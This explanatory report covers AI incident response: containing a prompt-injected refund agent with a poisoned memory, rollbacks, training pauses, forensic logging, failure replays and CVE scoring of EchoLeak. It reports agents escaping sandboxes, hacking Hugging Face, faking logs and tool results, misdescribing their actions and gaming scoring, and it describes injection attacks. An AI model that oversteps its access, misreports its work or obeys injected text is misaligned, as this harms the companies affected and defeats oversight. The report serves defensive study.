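Freezing the memory prevents new notes, but the agent can still act on a false note that is already there. Staff have to stop it from reading the suspect notes or restore an older copy of the memory. CoSAI wants them to make forensic copies before starting containment, including copies of the model's weights and of the database behind the retrieval source, but the agent may be paying fraudsters while they do so. The retailer can avoid most of this conflict by first revoking the refund key, which leaves the agent's memory untouched, and then copying the memory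 before resetting it.

### How OpenAI withdrew a model update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by combining a fast partial measure with a slower complete one. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
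|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Started a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Nobody had attacked the model, and OpenAI restored the earlier version before it had worked out the cause of the problem. It could do this because it had kept that version and knew which change had come just before the problem. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults across the deployment.

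The new system prompt had reached users sooner. OpenAI credits it with mitigating "much of the negative impact" but gives no measurement, so it's hard to say how much a company should rely on this step. OpenAI also couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

A company that rents its model has less control. The retailer can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it. It will learn of changes sooner if its contract requires the provider to announce updates. It can change its system prompt immediately, but shouldn't rely on a new prompt to stop payments.

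### A decision tree for the refund agent

At midnight an alarm reports three refunds of $150 to newly added bank accounts. The office opens at eight. The person on call can work through these questions without knowing the cause:

1. Could the agent make another wrong refund? Unless the answer is clearly no, revoke the refund key at the payment company and cancel any suspicious payments still waiting there. Let the agent continue to answer questions and tell customers that refunds will be late.
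2. Has anyone used the agent's keys from an unfamiliar address? If so, revoke all of them, including refresh tokens. If not, leave the agent its read access.
3. Has the agent sent anyone another customer's data? If so, remove its email tool, block outbound traffic and have employees answer the mail. If not, let the replies continue.
4. Do the emails behind the refunds share a sender or a phrase? If so, copy them and hold back any that match. If not, don't spend time on a filter.
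5. Did the memory, the policy pages or the system prompt change shortly before the first wrong refund? If so, copy the current version and then restore the previous one.
6. Did the provider change the model? If so, switch to the earlier version if it is still available.
7. Is the agent still doing harm? If so, shut it down and direct customers to a web form. If not, keep it running without the refund key, and have employees pay refunds in the morning.

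In this case, the on-call person revokes the key at 00:05. The payment company's log shows that only the retailer's own server has used it, and nobody finds a leak. Two of the three emails contain the same hidden sentence. The third contains nothing unusual, so a filter alone would have missed it, but the agent's memory has a note from the previous day that gives its sender standing approval for refunds. Staff save a copy of the memory, restore the version from two days earlier, and leave the agent answering questions overnight.

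Revoking the key before anyone has confirmed an attack is reasonable because a false alarm costs little. If 20 honest customers have to wait until morning and the retailer values each delay at $10, revocation costs $200. Leaving the key active could cost $48,000 by eight o'clock. Revocation therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability that the incident is real and would continue exceeds about 0.4% (200 / 48,000).

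After revoking the agent's key, the retailer should judge a full shutdown by how much further harm it would prevent. If the agent can do at most another $1,000 of harm without the key and a night offline costs $3,000 in lost sales, a shutdown isn't worth it even if the attack is certain. A leak of customer records would change this calculation.

Someone also needs the authority to act outside working hours. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, the engineers carry it out, and the lawyers must be consulted. Consulting lawyers makes sense for a long shutdown, but the retailer should let the person on call revoke the refund key without asking anyone.

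### Plans written before deployment

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides on In-Q-Tel's work, proposes that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan states what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause, which can take weeks. For the refund agent, it could contain the seven questions above, the location of each switch, and instructions for running the business without the agent until the investigation ends.

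Brennen also lists topics for a company's general policy on AI incidents, including who makes decisions, how staff preserve evidence, and whether to watch an attacker for a while (surveillance) or stop the attack at once (interdiction). The retailer might learn more about the fraudster by letting the agent reply to further emails, which is safe once the refund key no longer works.

In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% were unintentional. This supports starting containment without waiting for signs of an attacker. But the figure is a poor guide to the share of incidents caused by attacks today, because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies widely gave language models access to tools, and because victims may be less willing to publicise attacks than malfunctions.

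Saul writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers without such a plan improvise, and sometimes "the containment action causes more damage than the attacker". Killing an agent, for example, can corrupt the records it was updating.

Saul recommends that a company first map which business function each AI component serves. For each component, the company lists its options, such as revoking a key or returning to an earlier version, and describes their side effects in business terms. It then ranks the options for each kind of incident and decides who may accept the side effects. Saul wants that authority to depend on business impact as well as technical severity. The security team then practises the decisions with the engineers and the business owners. He suggests starting with a single system and including the consequences of doing nothing.

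AWS customers also lose time over unrecorded credentials. According to Saul, AI systems create service accounts, keys and trust relationships between agents, and these never appear in the inventories responders use. He recommends giving each one a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it. He bases his view that well-prepared teams respond fastest on his team's experience with customers, and gives no figures.

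The AI Safety Institute offers two criteria for judging whether such preparations are adequate. Observability is the extent to which staff can follow the system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions while it runs. Controllability is the degree to which they can limit the effects of its behaviour. The institute combines the two into four situations, and the refund agent could be in any of them:

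| | Staff can restrict the agent | Staff cannot restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can see what it does | They find the wrong refunds and revoke a key that only the agent uses | They see the refunds, but revoking the shared key would also stop the finance department's payments |
| Staff cannot see what it does | They have a separate switch for each tool but no logs, so they turn everything off | They learn of the refunds from the bank and cannot stop them |

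Without logs, responders tend to stop too much because they don't know which part is at fault. Separate keys let them cut off one part's access without stopping the rest. The institute wants responders to isolate the smallest unit they can, such as one outside service or one contaminated file, and to have a control channel that keeps working when the agent fails. The retailer already has such a channel if the person on call can revoke the refund key on the payment company's website.

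The two criteria have no scale, and a system can do well on one tool and badly on another. The institute illustrates them with invented scenarios. In one, a factory's agent reads a report with hidden instructions and orders an unauthorized shipment at night. With good controls, an automatic system blocks the order while the agent's other work continues. The scenario makes the aim clear but doesn't show that current tools would recognize the order as unauthorized.

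### Automatic shutdown and its outages

People are often too slow to contain an AI system by hand. The export from Cloudflare took less than four minutes, and an on-call engineer might need longer than that to open a laptop and log in. An automatic shutdown could take effect in seconds, but false alarms will also trigger it.

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 emails a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or ten a day. If each false alarm shuts the agent down for 15 minutes, customers lose two and a half hours of service every day. With one real attack a month, the retailer would have about 300 false shutdowns for each useful one, and staff would probably switch the monitor off. An attacker who discovered what text triggers the monitor could also send it to shut the agent down on the busiest shopping day of the year.

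Stopping an agent suddenly can cause further errors. If the agent has paid a refund but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded, it may pay again after a restart. Engineers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment company reject a second payment with the same number. They can also let the harness finish or cancel the current step before it stops the agent.

Fallback modes, which are reduced forms of service that the company has prepared for a failure, are a good answer to most of this objection. If an alarm only sends the suspicious email to an employee, ten false alarms a day lead to ten short reviews. If several alarms come within a few minutes, the harness can withdraw the refund tool and leave the rest of the service running. A full shutdown is necessary only if there are signs of a leak or if harm continues after these narrower measures.

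Switching to a fallback works only if the fallback is independent of the fault. A second agent that uses the same model, memory and key would probably repeat the error, and a queue for employees fails if nobody is there to read it. The company therefore has to test the switch under realistic load. CoSAI recommends discussing scenarios every quarter and adding technical drills in which staff test containment procedures and measure response times.

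The final decision to block an action should rest on simple rules where possible. The AI Safety Institute envisages AI that works out the cause of an incident and decides how far to contain it. Such a system could process far more logs than a person, but if it reads the same malicious report as the agent, the hidden text might deceive it too. A simple rule, such as a fixed limit on refunds per hour, doesn't have this weakness.

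### Pausing work across a company

A developer may have the same model running in hundreds of places, so stopping one agent may leave the others able to do the same thing. This can happen even before release, during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The developer lets the agent use tools in many practice environments, and if one is badly sealed, the agent can reach real systems from it. Pausing training can therefore help contain an incident.

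OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the time to strengthen its monitoring, its network controls and the isolation of its training systems. It then resumed smaller projects under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused.

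The measures also covered Astra, a model still in development, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes had played no part in the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company included Astra because early evidence suggested the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

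According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped outside companies' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the three evaluation accidents it had disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its own tests of such models. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but that some environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or the company had improved an automatic monitor. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic lifted the pause on outside evaluations and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

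These pauses slowed the companies' research and may have delayed releases, but customers could continue to use existing models. A broad pause is therefore easier to accept than shutting down a service on which other businesses depend. The benefit is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe the incidents that the paused runs would have caused. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* describes Anthropic's pause as smaller than OpenAI's. It also argues that when a monitor blocks an escape attempt, it must also alert a person, who must investigate.

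A company-wide pause also works only if everyone follows it, and an employee can bypass it by accident by starting an agent with an old configuration. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its staff from unintentionally running agents with weaker safeguards. Because its accidents happened on other companies' systems, it has also asked outside testers to adopt similar precautions.

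## Evidence and the search for the cause

Once the refund agent can't do any more harm, investigators can look for the cause. The server's ordinary logs show that the harness contacted the payment company at 23:41 and that $150 went to a new account. To find out why the agent paid, investigators also need the model's inputs and outputs from before the payment.

### What to record

| Record | What investigators learn from it | How a company loses it |
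|---|---|---|
| Exact model and checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Which weights produced the output | The provider updates the model and keeps its name |
| System prompt | Which rules the model had that night | Staff overwrite the old text |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How random the word choice was | A software update changes the defaults |
| Retrieved documents | Which passages the model read | Someone edits or deletes the page |
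| Memory | Which notes the agent relied on | The agent rewrites them |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What the agent tried, and what came back | The harness logs only successful calls |
| Reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it acts | Which considerations led to the action | The provider returns only a summary |
| Delegated permissions | What the agent could do, and for whom | Tokens expire and roles change |

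Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they do no damage. But if the agent tried to pay $5,000, then $1,000, then $200, and only the last payment went through, the two rejected calls suggest that it was searching for the limit.

The retailer has to save all this while the agent works, because most of it will be gone or changed by the time anyone notices a wrong refund. It may also need a contract that requires the provider to identify which checkpoint produced each answer.

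The agent must not be able to change the log, as the Key Practices also advise. The harness can send each entry to a separate storage service, using a key that can add entries but not edit or delete them.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records during an evaluation in which they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some agents edited log files inside their sandboxes, the sealed environments they worked in. This didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. But agents also learned to tamper with the program that ran their tool calls, so that a transcript could contain one command and a false result while a different command ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) include such fakes. Those found were small, obvious tests, but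 Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

A securely stored log can still be wrong if the agent controls what goes into it. Investigators need a second record from a system outside the agent's control, such as the payment company's own list of refunds.

They should check an agent's account of its actions in the same way, because it can be false, as it was in the Replit case. At Hugging Face, an agent described a malicious change to a private code repository as temporary network diagnostics. Agents are often more candid in their reasoning traces, where OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating. But the same model writes both the trace and the account, and it can leave important facts out of either.

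### Reproducing a failure

Investigators who have the full record can put the same input to the same model and see whether it fails again. Because the output varies, one replay proves little. Suppose the agent pays a fraudulent email with probability p each time it reads it. It refuses with probability 1 − p, and if the replays are independent, it refuses all n times with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one wrong payment is therefore

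1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of replays, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replays is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). With a 1% failure rate, that is −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so investigators need 299 replays.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 50 replays | Replays for a 95% chance |
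|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

For rare failures, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. Investigators can also use the formula to work out what a clean result rules out. If 299 replays produce no wrong payment, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a fraudster who sends the email 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

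The calculation assumes that the conditions stay the same and that one replay doesn't influence the next. If the agent keeps its memory between replays, it may learn from the first one. If the software reuses a stored answer or the same random seed, 299 replays provide no more evidence than one. The refund tool also has to be a dummy so that the replays don't send the fraudster real money, but a model that detects the dummy may behave differently.

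Long tasks are harder to reproduce because a small early difference can change what an agent does later. Investigators can save the agent's state just before the harmful step and replay from there, but this doesn't show how the agent reached that state. Some failures also occur only when several agents interact. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, so nobody could reproduce the failure by running one agent alone.

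### Separating the trigger from the cause

The trigger is the event that set off a particular failure. The enabling flaw is the weakness that let the trigger do harm, and the underlying cause is the reason the flaw existed. In the refund case, the trigger was an ordinary email whose sender had standing approval, according to a false note in the agent's memory. The enabling flaw was that the agent could store a customer's claim as an approval. The underlying cause may be that the retailer switched on the memory feature without asking who could write to it. Blocking the sender removes only the trigger, so the next fraudster can exploit the same flaw from another address.

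To locate the flaw, investigators can restore everything to its state on the night of the incident and then change one thing at a time. The counts below are invented.

| Suspected source | What they change | Wrong payments in 300 replays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60 |
| Data | Remove the note from memory | 0 |
| Model | Use the previous checkpoint | 57 |
| Prompt | Restore last month's system prompt | 63 |
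| Tool | Replace the order lookup with a tested copy | 58 |
| Operator | Undo the settings staff changed last week | 61 |

The note was necessary for the failure. The other differences are no larger than chance would produce, since at a 20% failure rate the number of wrong payments in 300 replays typically varies by about seven. For rarer failures, 300 replays are too few for such comparisons, because a drop from three wrong payments to one is almost no evidence of a real difference.

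Operators can cause incidents through wrong settings or false instructions. In Anthropic's evaluation accidents, for example, the model was wrongly told that it was in an offline simulation. An investigator could rerun such a task in a sealed copy of the environment, replace the false description with a true one, and see whether the model still attacked.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when causes combine. If the new checkpoint acts on the note but the old one does not, removing the note or restoring the old checkpoint will stop the payments, and the explanation should include both the note and the new checkpoint. If the note and a hidden sentence in the email are each enough to cause the payments, removing only one may change little. Testing every combination of five on-or-off changes would take 9,600 replays (32 combinations at 300 replays each), so it makes sense to start with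 single changes and then test the most likely pairs.

To find out why the retailer allowed customers' claims into the agent's memory, investigators have to read the change records and talk to the people who approved the feature, because replays can't show the reason.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers. The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

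| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the package service, and shut it down |
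| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
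| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The responders of 27 June already knew the two central facts, that agents were leaving each other messages and using the package service to reach other systems. They made their decision two weeks before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. After the shutdown of 5 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the evidence of how much the agents were communicating hadn't reached the leaders in charge of incident response when they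 decided whether to resume.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says its present monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but outsiders haven't checked it, and OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what to look for.

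The two companies made the connection by matching evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already revoked two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the case. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own logs. The match would have been harder if either company had deleted its records.

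### Analysing 17,000 actions

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to establish the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days, but gives no measurements.

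Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and a filter can't distinguish an attacker from a victim by the text alone. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

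Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters for them. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small company that lacks the hardware could instead ask its provider in advance how to get filters lifted for incident work.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators recovered these from a sandbox the agents had used, then matched them with the platform's own logs. They concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions.

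Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string that proves a task is solved. They didn't submit it, because they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

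The independent account of the motive is better supported, because a list of commands can show what an agent took but rarely why. Anyone who saw only the commands would reasonably have suspected the agent of stealing the answers.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and the independent investigators published their 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

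The evidence linking impossible tasks to use of the message board is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The two factors are hard to separate because an agent with an impossible task keeps working until its budget runs out.

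Impossible tasks were the trigger, and the package service was the main enabling flaw. OpenAI looked for the underlying cause in training and found cases in which a model had been rewarded for getting around an obstacle in a way nobody intended. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In one training run behind the research model, agents tried to probe forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on, and they began to share more significant information without permission.

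These findings fit the explanation that training reinforced the behaviour, but they don't prove it. A controlled test would mean training the same model again without the faulty rewards, which would be very expensive, and OpenAI reports no such test. The findings also cast some doubt on the word "rare", since agents had been leaving messages and reaching the internet since May.

In one experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI calls this result preliminary. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Testing all four combinations of old or new harness with old or new prompt would settle this.

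### The independent investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep these models under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to say where it had removed something important, and they say they did so in every case.

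They got about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators' check on whether the data were complete is worth copying. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, based on a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to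 the exact action and another six to a likely author.

The larger set changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had faked tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. They checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

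Investigators found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

The investigators couldn't read millions of words of transcript in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, which they describe as a serious limitation. The model overlooked a large part of the data for one early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also been one of the models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They checked samples by hand, but using another model or checking more by hand would have made the check more independent.

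Investigators also couldn't run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out replays. A company can avoid this conflict by keeping one copy of the model in a sealed environment for investigators.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for independence. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests that the law should require this after severe incidents. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again and that this affected some wording choices, but they stand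 by their conclusions.

The objection matters most for the underlying cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders also investigate which training runs reinforced a behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI produced good independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but the public still has only OpenAI's account of how they came to behave that way.

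### Keeping prompts without exposing the people in them

The refund agent's log contains customers' names, addresses, bank details and complaints. Investigators need the exact emails, but a thief could steal any email the company stores, and an employee could misuse it. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose, and when a log is kept in case something goes wrong, it is not obvious when it should be deleted.

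Short log retention is risky because incidents can begin long before anyone investigates them. In OpenAI's case, 68 days passed between the first message on the package service and the alert of 19 July. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest records. But at 2,000 emails a day, keeping emails for 90 days instead of 30 raises the number a thief could steal from 60,000 to 180,000.

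Removing private data before storage can destroy evidence. If the software deletes every bank account number, nobody can see that three refunds went to the same account. If it converts emails to plain text, it may lose the white-on-white formatting that shows someone hid a sentence.

It is better to replace each account number with a code that stays the same wherever the number appears, and to keep the list matching codes to numbers under a separate key. The codes should be random, because if a public formula generated them, a thief could run it on every possible account number and match the results.

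The retailer can also keep different records for different periods. It might store times, model versions, amounts and tool calls for a year, with codes in place of customer details, and the full emails, encrypted, for 90 days. When an incident starts, staff copy the relevant emails to a restricted store and suspend their deletion until the investigation ends. Two people should have to approve access to the full emails, and the system should record which emails are opened. This scheme still loses the full text of anything older than 90 days. A company whose agent handles medical records might reasonably choose a shorter period and accept a greater risk of not finding an incident's cause.

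A company can let outside investigators read its data on site instead of sending them copies. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts on its premises but publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI set these terms to protect trade secrets, but the same arrangement would work for customers' emails.

Credentials need stricter treatment than the rest of the evidence because they remain usable. On 19 July, agents from another OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Staff should therefore revoke every credential found in the evidence and move the evidence somewhere agents cannot read.

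## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and how severe it is

Once investigators find the flaw behind an incident, the company has to record it and decide who should repair it and how soon. CVE numbers and CVSS scores work for flaws in conventional software and for some flaws in AI systems. How well they work for an AI system depends on whether the flaw is in the code, in the way engineers connected the model to data and tools, or in the model's weights.

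### Bugs, design flaws and weaknesses in the weights

Langflow is a free program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Expel, a company that monitors its clients' networks for attacks, lists six flaws in it as the most pressing. One, CVE-2025-3248, let outsiders run code on the server because the program didn't check who they were. Another, CVE-2026-55255, let any logged-in user run somebody else's workflow by supplying its identifier. Both are ordinary software bugs that attackers could exploit without making a model misbehave, and the developers fixed them by correcting the code.

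EchoLeak was a design flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft meant Copilot to read incoming email and search an employee's files, but together these functions let an outsider's email direct the search. The refund agent has a similar flaw if it can store a customer's claim in its memory as an approval. Engineers can often fix such a flaw by changing how the parts of the system connect, without changing the model.

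A behavioural weakness comes from what a model learned in training. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) gives the example of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, measures how their confidence differs between records they were and weren't trained on, and looks for the same difference in the real model's answers. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, an attacker who finds that someone's record was used learns that person's diagnosis. There is no faulty code to fix, but the provider can round the confidence values it returns, or add noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the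 model.

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability roughly as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Large suppliers usually decide whether a flaw in their own product qualifies, because the program authorises them to issue CVE numbers.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Who repairs it | Fit with the CVE rules |
|---|---|---|---|
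| Ordinary bug | Langflow's missing identity check | The program's developers | Good |
| Design flaw in a product | EchoLeak | The supplier | Good, if someone can describe a particular breach |
| Design flaw in one company's own system | The refund agent's memory | The retailer | None, because nobody else uses the system |
| Behavioural weakness | Membership inference | The model's provider | Poor, because there is no faulty component to name |

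### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of an AI security company, found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would later retrieve and follow, passing private information to the outsider. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, the researchers reported several such attack chains to Microsoft's Security Response Center.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the material that could be exposed. An attacker could get only what Copilot was able to read on that employee's behalf and had in its context at the time, so an email to a finance director was more dangerous than one to a trainee.

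Aim Labs called this type of flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes a language model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, that customers didn't need to act, and that there was no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June.

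### How one flaw got two scores

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds information to CVE entries, often including its own severity score. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), and the NVD rated it 7.5 (high). The record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, contains both vectors, the strings of choices that anyone can use to recalculate the scores.

Under CVSS version 3.1, each choice stands for a number. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attack comes over a network (0.85), isn't complex (0.77), and needs neither privileges (0.85) nor any action by a user (0.85). The formula multiplies these to measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

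8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The damage depends on the impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). A high impact counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0, and the formula combines the three values as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A). Both parties chose high for confidentiality and none for availability. They disagreed about integrity and about scope, which is whether the harm extends beyond what is controlled by the authority that manages access to the flawed part of the system.

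The NVD chose no impact on integrity, so the combined damage is 0.56. It also judged the scope unchanged, in which case the formula multiplies the damage by 6.42 and adds the result to the first number:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft chose a low impact on integrity, so the combined damage is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568. It judged that the scope changes, which calls for a different formula and adds 8% to the total:

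7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

The same formulas give the score for each combination of the two disputed choices:

| | No impact on integrity | Low impact on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The judgement about scope changes either score by 1.1 points. If Microsoft had judged the scope unchanged, its score would have dropped from critical to high. But scope doesn't explain the whole gap, since the NVD's score would have risen only to 8.6 if it had judged the scope changed.

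Neither Microsoft nor the NVD published reasons with its vector. Microsoft may have regarded Copilot as one system and SharePoint or Teams as others, while the NVD may have treated Microsoft 365 as a single system in which Copilot used an employee's existing access. Both readings are defensible, and the problem will keep arising with AI assistants because they are designed to combine data from several services. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records that Microsoft used the same vector for a second Copilot flaw in October 2025, so Microsoft seems to apply its reading consistently.

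The two agreed that the attack required no user interaction, but that is also open to doubt. The victim didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. If that counts as user interaction, the user interaction factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and Microsoft's score falls to 8.2.

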